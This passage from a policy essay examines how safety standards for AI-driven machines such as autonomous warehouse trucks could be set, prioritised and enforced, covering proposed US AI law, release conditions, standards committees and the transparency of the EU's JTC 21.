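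*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlines a proposed law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and auditors with access like an employee's. Laboratories would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the large companies they are supposed to restrain. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs while makers of small specialised models cannot. This is a fair objection to imposing the same costs on every developer, and lawmakers could meet much of it by limiting the heaviest duties to the most capable models. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous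 too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law on the subject. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what the party will do about AI.

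### Evidence against the argument

Aviation is the best evidence that competition doesn't have to come at the expense of safety. The FAA responded to the House inquiry that its processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The inquiry called it extraordinary that a newly certified aircraft model had crashed twice after two decades of advances in safety. Boeing and Airbus competed fiercely throughout those decades, but they needed approval before they could sell an aircraft, and independent investigators examined their accidents. Warehouse trucks and AI laboratories have been subject to much less prior approval and independent investigation.

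Missing standards can also slow companies down. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, says nearly all manufacturers of radio equipment had to plan for an expensive outside assessment because the EU's cybersecurity duties for their products had no harmonised standard until 2025. The revision of one cement industry standard has taken more than a decade, and manufacturers had to look for other approaches.

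A missing standard can delay careful companies more than careless ones. According to Ahmadi and Haas, machinery makers without a harmonised standard must still assess the risks by current technical standards, and should follow the latest science to avoid liability. A careful company may spend months working out what that means, while a careless one releases without doing so. In the two-firm example, the missing standard makes waiting less profitable, so a good standard could help both safety and adoption.

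Liability for AI products is also getting stricter in Europe. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. If a maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, a court can presume that the product was defective. The directive should apply to the trucks that the warehouse company ordered for March 2027, which makes poor records riskier for their maker.

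Insurance can make a company pay for a possible loss before release. If an insurer charges less for trucks with good test results, even a manager who thinks an accident unlikely has a reason to test. But an insurer needs loss records to set the price. Without them, it may charge every truck maker the same, which removes the reward for testing, or refuse to cover harm caused by AI.

An early standard can also do harm. For *The State of Industrial Robotics*, Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020) interviewed people at nine European robot makers, manufacturers and research institutes. One manufacturer called robots that work beside people "slow-motion robotics", because a safety standard limits their speed and force. Such limits protect people from the robots available when the standard was written, but they may also exclude a robot that could safely move faster because it detects people approaching.

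A standard with a poor test would be worse. Suppose a committee had required pedestrian detectors to reach 93 percent accuracy on a set of images, the figure in the SMIRK research example. A truck maker could pass with a detector that misses far too many people, and cite the standard in court as evidence of care. Its expected liability could fall below 2, and releasing early would again be profitable.

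### Conditions to set before release

A company can protect its judgment by writing down its release conditions before it knows the test results or a competitor's launch date. Pistillo reports criticism that the laboratories' policies are too vague for this. People could reasonably disagree, for instance, about when a model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone building a weapon. He cites British government guidance that thresholds should be specific enough for observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has crossed them.

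The truck maker could set conditions like these:

| Subject | Condition | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 30,000 varied encounters without a miss, using the version for sale | Outside assessor |
| Known gaps | An operating limit for every situation that the tests did not cover | Outside assessor and customer |
| Slowing the trucks | A limit of 1 metre per second after two missed pedestrians in a customer's first year | Customer |
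| Changes to the conditions | Written reasons, and no effect until the next model | Independent board members |

The third condition should slow a bad fleet without often slowing a good one. At the limit of one failure per million hours, a fleet of 200 trucks averages 0.4 misses a year and has about a 6 percent chance of two or more. A fleet that fails ten times as often averages four misses a year and has about a 91 percent chance of two or more. The rule works only if the customer records its near misses.

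The last condition applies if a competitor releases first. The company may respond by cutting its price or by selling trucks that run slowly behind a safety scanner, but it must not decide that 10,000 encounters were enough. The competitor's launch isn't evidence about the company's own detector, and the competitor may have done less testing.

### Who should enforce them

Managers who set a condition can usually remove it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Independent board members are a better check, but they also answer to shareholders who may want an early launch. The warehouse company buying the trucks can do more. It could refuse to pay until an outside assessor confirms the evidence, and could keep the right to return the trucks. But it also faces pressure from its own competitors, and the staff who walk in the aisles have no say in the contract.

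An outside assessor needs the power to refuse approval. METR and Redwood Research could find weaknesses at OpenAI, but they had no authority to keep training paused until they had checked the fixes. An assessor also needs to be independent of the company it checks. Boeing's employees had formal duties to the FAA while still working for Boeing. An assessor is in a similar position if the truck maker can replace it after a refusal.

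A public authority should have the power to stop a release when it could harm people who never agreed to the risk. European authorities can already order a dangerous machine off the market, but usually only after it has gone on sale. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block the training or release of the most capable AI models. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan has no check on the officials who would hold this power. Lawmakers could require the authority to publish its criteria, decide by a deadline and defend its refusals in court.

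The truck maker doesn't have to wait for such a law. It could make the assessor's approval a term of every sale and let the customer choose the assessor.

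## Choosing what to standardise first

The warehouse company can choose its own outside assessor, but the assessor still needs criteria for judging the pedestrian detector. Many of the necessary standards are missing, and no committee can write them all at once. Few engineers know both neural networks and functional safety, and those who do usually work on standards alongside another job.

Suppose a committee has 20 such experts, and each can spare 40 days a year, for a total of 800 days. A standard on operating limits takes 400 days, and one on acceptable failure rates takes 2,400. In three years, the committee could write either the standard on failure rates or six standards like the one on operating limits. These figures are invented, but any real committee faces this kind of choice.

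### Four criteria

The committee can compare topics by how much harm a standard would prevent, whether the science behind it is ready, whether other standards depend on it, and how long it would take to write.

To estimate how much harm a standard would prevent, the committee has to consider how often the hazard injures people, how badly, and how many companies would act differently because of the standard. It has few figures to work with, since an employer can complete OSHA's injury form without mentioning software.

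The science is ready for a standard if two competent teams can apply the same method to the same machine and get about the same answer. The European Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards similarly requires that a standard leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests be reproducible. A method for measuring a truck's stopping distance would easily meet these criteria. A method for judging whether a set of training images is varied enough would fail, because two teams could choose different postures, clothes and lighting.

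Europe's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 illustrates why dependence matters. The Commission rejected this management standard, and Europe needed a new one, partly because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A late delivery of trucks is therefore a risk only under the ISO definition.

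The time it takes to write a standard depends on how much experts disagree about its content, as well as on its length. They can argue for months over a list of definitions that is only a few pages long.

These criteria often conflict. Assessors and buyers would probably most like a standard that sets an accepted failure rate for neural networks, which would let the warehouse company reject a poor detector without working out a target itself. But the science needed to set that rate is not ready, and a badly chosen rate could protect careless suppliers in court. The committee could finish a glossary fairly soon, and every later standard would use it, but it would not directly prevent accidents.

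### What other bodies have put first

The National Academies committee did not rank topics, but it called it essential to harmonise general AI standards with the safety standards of particular industries. Each industry has its own way of managing risk, and regulators get involved at different times. The FAA usually takes part early in the development of an aircraft system, while NHTSA, which regulates road vehicles, more often gets involved near the end. A general AI standard designed for one of these arrangements could work badly for the other.

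The committee expects TS 22440, the draft specification on AI in functional safety, to help connect the two. It is general, but committees for machinery, process plants and road vehicles could build their own standards on it.

NIST, the US government's standards institute, sorts topics by urgency and readiness in its 2024 plan for global engagement on AI standards, AI 100-5. The plan treats terminology and testing methods as urgent and ready for standards work, and separates them from topics that need more basic research. Under this scheme, a topic can be urgent but not ready. But NIST was considering AI in general, and its view of testing seems optimistic for a pedestrian detector. Engineers know how to count encounters and misses, but they have no agreed list of encounters to include in a test.

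In 2026 NIST turned to agents, focusing on their security, how to identify them, and how they work with other software. The subject scores well for readiness because NIST has long experience with controlling access to computers. An agent with a verifiable identity might have been easier to trace after a break-in like the one at Medicare, but this work will do little to make the brake on a truck safer.

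Government priorities can also change faster than a committee can write a standard. NIST asked the public for input on AI standards in December 2023 because of an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump rescinded in 2025.

For robots, Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory testing and certification, with industry-led standards to guide companies until laws catch up. The National Academies propose a test like a driving test, in which a machine would have to demonstrate a set of skills to a qualified observer in different light and weather. Winfield and Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" that would record what a robot does while it operates. A committee could probably standardise a recorder sooner than a test, because it would have to agree on what to store but not on what counts as a pass.

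In Europe, JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, has worked on its subjects in parallel. Drafts on quality management, risk management and cybersecurity had reached public enquiry by May 2026, but only the quality management standard had been published by October.

JTC 21 seems to have based this order more on which standards it could prepare soonest than on which would prevent the most harm. Companies have used quality management standards for decades, so it had models to adapt. If it had prioritised preventing harm, it would probably have started with accuracy and robustness, which more directly affect whether a machine hits someone.

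Working on all the standards at once also has drawbacks. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials and researchers reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. A group writing tests of accuracy, for instance, may be unable to finish until the group on risk management has decided which harms matter most.

### Seven candidates

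The scores below run from 1 to 5, and a higher score is always a reason to start sooner. They are judgments, and a committee with different experience could reasonably change many of them by a point.

| Candidate | Harm prevented | Science ready | Others depend on it | Quick to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms and levels of handover | 1: prevents misunderstandings, not collisions | 5: usable scales exist | 5: every other standard needs them | 4: short, but experts argue over definitions |
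| Stated operating limits | 3: keep machines out of untested conditions | 4: car makers already write them | 5: test results apply only within them | 4: mainly a list of conditions to state |
| Decision logs and incident reports | 3: help prevent repeats, not first accidents | 5: aircraft recorders are a model | 4: later standards need the data | 3: privacy and formats need agreement |
| Change control | 3: keeps out untested versions | 3: unclear how much evidence survives retraining | 3: other approvals go out of date without it | 3: the FDA's scheme needs adapting |
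| Independent conventional safety system | 5: stops the machine when the network is wrong | 4: simple parts, but shared causes of failure are hard to find | 2: mostly stands alone | 3: the safe response differs between machines |
| Tests of human oversight | 3: expose overseers who cannot respond in time | 2: few experiments on missed warnings | 2: only some assurance cases rely on a person | 2: need trials with real operators |
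| Numerical acceptance thresholds | 5: keep poor networks out of use | 1: no agreed way to link image scores to injuries | 3: assessors and insurers would use them | 1: need years of research first |

If all four criteria have equal weight, operating limits come first. A committee that cares most about injuries might give harm three times the weight of each other criterion.

| Candidate | Equal weights | Harm counted three times |
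|---|---|---|
| Stated operating limits | 16 (first) | 22 (second) |
| Shared terms and levels of handover | 15 (joint second) | 17 (sixth) |
| Decision logs and incident reports | 15 (joint second) | 21 (third) |
| Independent conventional safety system | 14 (fourth) | 24 (first) |
| Change control | 12 (fifth) | 18 (fifth) |
| Numerical acceptance thresholds | 10 (sixth) | 20 (fourth) |
| Tests of human oversight | 9 (seventh) | 15 (seventh) |

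The conventional safety system moves into first place once harm counts more than twice as much as each of the other criteria. Shared terms drop from joint second to sixth. Thresholds rise to fourth, but giving harm more weight can never put them first, because the conventional safety system scores the same on harm and higher in total on the other criteria. Even if the committee counted harm three times and ignored readiness, thresholds would come second, one point behind.

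### What the totals leave out

Adding up scores lets a high score for harm make up for a low one for readiness. But a committee cannot standardise a method that nobody has developed, however many injuries it would prevent. The committee could instead treat readiness as an entry condition and start only on topics that score at least 3 for it. It would then refer thresholds and tests of human oversight to researchers and set a date to reconsider them.

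Dependence between standards affects the order of work more than the totals reflect. The committee can't require a separate safety system for machines that "act alone" until it agrees what that means, so it has to settle the basic terms early, even if it gives harm the most weight. A standard on operating limits can define the ten or so words it needs, so the committee doesn't have to finish a glossary first.

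Tests of human oversight arguably deserve a higher score than the low one they received. The AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so companies will have to claim that they have it, whether or not anyone can test the claim. A committee could also soon require companies to compare the time an overseer needs with the time the hazard allows, since this takes only a stopwatch and some arithmetic. Measuring how many mistakes an overseer catches after a quiet year would have to wait.

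The committee could split thresholds in the same way. It could specify how suppliers report test results, including the number of encounters, the number missed, the confidence level and the conditions, without setting a limit on misses. Buyers could then compare detectors, and researchers would get consistent data for working out a limit.

A committee with 20 experts could therefore start with two groups. One would write the standard on operating limits and define the terms it needs. The other, made up mainly of functional safety engineers, would write the requirements for conventional safety systems. Standards for logs and incident reports should follow soon after, partly because those records would supply the injury figures that the committee now has to guess when it scores harm.

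### Process and performance

A process standard sets out how a company should work, while a performance standard sets out what the machine must achieve. For the pedestrian detector, a process standard might require the supplier to have a procedure for testing it on people in unusual postures. A performance standard might require the truck to brake for a crouching dummy 3 metres away in dim light.

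EN 18286, the quality management standard, is a process standard. The Commission's checklist generally calls for requirements on the design and properties of the product, not on a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 does not fit this well, but Article 17 of the AI Act requires a quality management system, which is a property of a company.

A committee can write a process standard before anyone knows what the right failure rate is, and the standard doesn't rule out new designs. A good process may also uncover a hazard that no standard test includes. But an assessor who confirms that the supplier followed its procedures still does not know how often the product fails, as is also true of ordinary software under IEC 61508.

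Performance standards measure the result directly, but suppliers can design machines to pass the test. The National Academies committee wants a panel of experts to keep changing and randomising the test scenarios, and to add new ones based on recent failures. An independent, publicly funded body would publish the results regularly, as happens with car crash tests. Suppliers would then have a reason to exceed the minimum, because customers could see the difference.

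Random selection can work well even when the test is small. Suppose a detector always fails in 30 of the trucks' 600 combinations of posture, clothing, lighting and concealment. If the panel draws 60 combinations at random for each test, the draw has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of the 30. If the panel used the same 60 every time, the supplier could train the detector on those and leave most of its other weaknesses unfixed.

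Such a test could reject bad detectors, but passing it would not show that a detector meets the trucks' target. Fifty varied runs for each of the 60 combinations make 3,000 runs, which would take 30 days at 100 a day. If the truck missed nothing, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its miss rate at 1 in 1,000 for similar conditions, ten times the rate the warehouse company can accept.

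Simulation could extend the test, and the National Academies suggest using real test grounds partly to check that the simulator is accurate.

The committee will probably need both performance tests and process requirements. Performance tests work better where the result is easy to measure, as with stopping distance or the completeness of a log. Process requirements are more useful for choosing training data and controlling changes, because these are harder to test on the finished machine.

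### General and sector standards

Experts write a general standard once for all industries, which saves them time and keeps the terms consistent, but such a standard can rarely contain a useful number. The international committee on AI standards has more than 50 general projects and proposals, according to the National Academies.

A single target for all vehicles would be too lenient for fast ones or needlessly strict for slow ones. The trucks' target allows 1 missed pedestrian in 10,000 because a slow truck would badly hurt perhaps 1 in 20 of those missed. A faster vehicle might badly hurt 1 in 2, so with the same number of encounters and the same tolerance for injuries, it could miss only 1 in 100,000.

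Sector standards can set suitable figures, but a sector committee that waits for the general standard may lose years, as the process industry did in the 1990s. If it goes ahead first, it may choose terms that later clash with the general standard. Perlo and colleagues already describe the overlapping requirements of the AI Act and the EU's machinery law as "confusing and tangled", and warn that writing new rules without considering existing ones could make robots less safe.

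General standards are best suited to defining levels of handover, the basic contents of a log, and how suppliers report test results. Sector standards should contain the operating limits for each type of machine, its safe response to a fault, and eventually its failure rates. Small industries without their own committee would have to rely on the general standards for longer.

### Faster documents

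ISO and the IEC can publish some documents with less agreement than a full international standard needs. A publicly available specification needs only a simple majority of the committee's voting members, and a technical specification needs two-thirds. A full standard needs the same two-thirds and must also go to a vote of all the national bodies, where it fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it.

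If 30 countries vote in a committee, 16 can publish a publicly available specification that the other 14 oppose. The countries that lost may ignore the document or write their own, and truck makers would have to meet different requirements in different markets. Much of the value of a standard comes from everyone using the same one, so losing that can outweigh the benefit of saving a year of negotiation.

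Giving a specification an expiry date reduces the damage from a mistake in it. ISO reviews technical specifications within three years and recommends a maximum life of six years, so a badly chosen test need not last for decades. A committee could publish a provisional failure rate as a technical specification, on condition that companies using it report every pedestrian their machines fail to detect. The committee could then use that data to write the next version. However, a warehouse truck can easily outlast a six-year document, and its owner needs to know which requirements apply after the document expires. The committee also has to make time to write the replacement, or companies will have no specification to follow.

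In Europe a technical specification does not by itself give a presumption of conformity. The AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" that do give one if harmonised standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short, and that it was also considering guidance to fill the gaps. Common specifications or guidance would be quicker than waiting for consensus, but the Commission would lose much of the practical knowledge that engineers bring to a committee.

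The National Academies also suggest "sandboxes", in which companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. Singapore and the EU have started to use them for AI. For instance, a labour inspectorate could supervise ten trucks in one warehouse for a year and give the results to the committee. The trial would let the committee see how a draft requirement works before every company has to follow it, though it would not replace a standard.

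### Who sits on the committees

Engineers can calculate how many serious injuries a given miss rate will cause, but their expertise does not qualify them to decide how many are acceptable, especially when the injured people would be someone else's staff. Who sits on a committee therefore matters more when it sets acceptance thresholds than when it sets, for example, the format of a log.

In *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) raised a broader concern. EU lawmakers appeared to rely on technical standards to explain how companies should protect fundamental rights, but the bodies that write those standards seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret such rights. Standards bodies have much more experience with physical safety, though deciding how many injuries are tolerable is still partly a political choice.

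It is hard to find out who sits on JTC 21. Euronews (2025) reported a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying. Of 143 members, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together about 55 percent. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two. Only 9 percent came from civil society.

The Commission cites a survey of JTC 21's working groups that seems to contradict this. In the survey, which began in March 2025, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

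Both figures could be right. If seven of the 24 consultants described themselves as independents, the count for companies and consultancies would fall from 78 to 71, just under half of the 143 members. The survey also combines four groups that may want different things, so it does not show that civil society has much influence. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer the survey. Neither figure shows who does most of the drafting.

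The Commission defends a central role for industry, arguing that standards need detailed technical knowledge and that companies are their main users. This is a good argument for having many engineers on the committee, but a weaker one for letting them alone decide how much risk other people should bear.

The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests in standards work. Small Business Standards receives about €1.65 million a year, the consumer group ANEC €1.37 million, the environmental group ECOS €833,000 and the ETUC, which represents workers, €366,000. This money covers all their EU-funded standards work, not only AI. The groups still struggle with the long process, the cost of taking part and a shortage of people who know how standards are made.

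Small businesses and unions have some influence in JTC 21. Small Business Standards leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, and the ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. But the national standards bodies decide committee votes, so a union that wants a stricter limit has to persuade them too.

### Opening the committee room

ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers readers who want details of a draft to their national standards body, because all unfinished projects are confidential. Under the code of conduct of CEN and CENELEC, participants need consent to reveal who said something in a meeting or whom that person works for. The committee's online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

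Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but by then the committee has usually made the main choices, and outsiders cannot see which alternatives it rejected.

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission about this while preparing its count. In a reply that the group published, the European Commission (2025) said it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The group wanted JTC 21 to publish its members' affiliations, its minutes and its working documents, and it wanted consultants to name their clients.

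The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025. Among other things, she asked the Commission how it could reconcile its position with a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which refers to "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work. The Commission accepted in its February 2026 reply that it has to monitor the process and check the finished standards. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21.

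The Court ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission still refused to apply the ruling to the committee's drafts and minutes, arguing that drafts are not yet part of EU law. It added that releasing these papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman notes that the Court did not decide whether the public also has an overriding interest in agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She wanted to know whether the Commission has legal powers to demand more openness from the standards bodies. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent, but she cannot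 force it to comply.

Confidentiality is useful because an engineer may be more willing to tell a committee that her company's detector misses crouching workers if competitors cannot quote her. Publishing every working document could drive such conversations into private meetings, where nobody would record them.

This is a much weaker reason for hiding where the members work. A committee can publish its members' employers and the consultants' clients without revealing who said what. For a numerical threshold, it should also publish the proposed figures, the reasons for the final choice and any dissent. A warehouse worker could then find out that truck makers had asked for a limit of 1 missed pedestrian in 10,000 and the unions for 1 in 50,000, and why the committee chose its figure.
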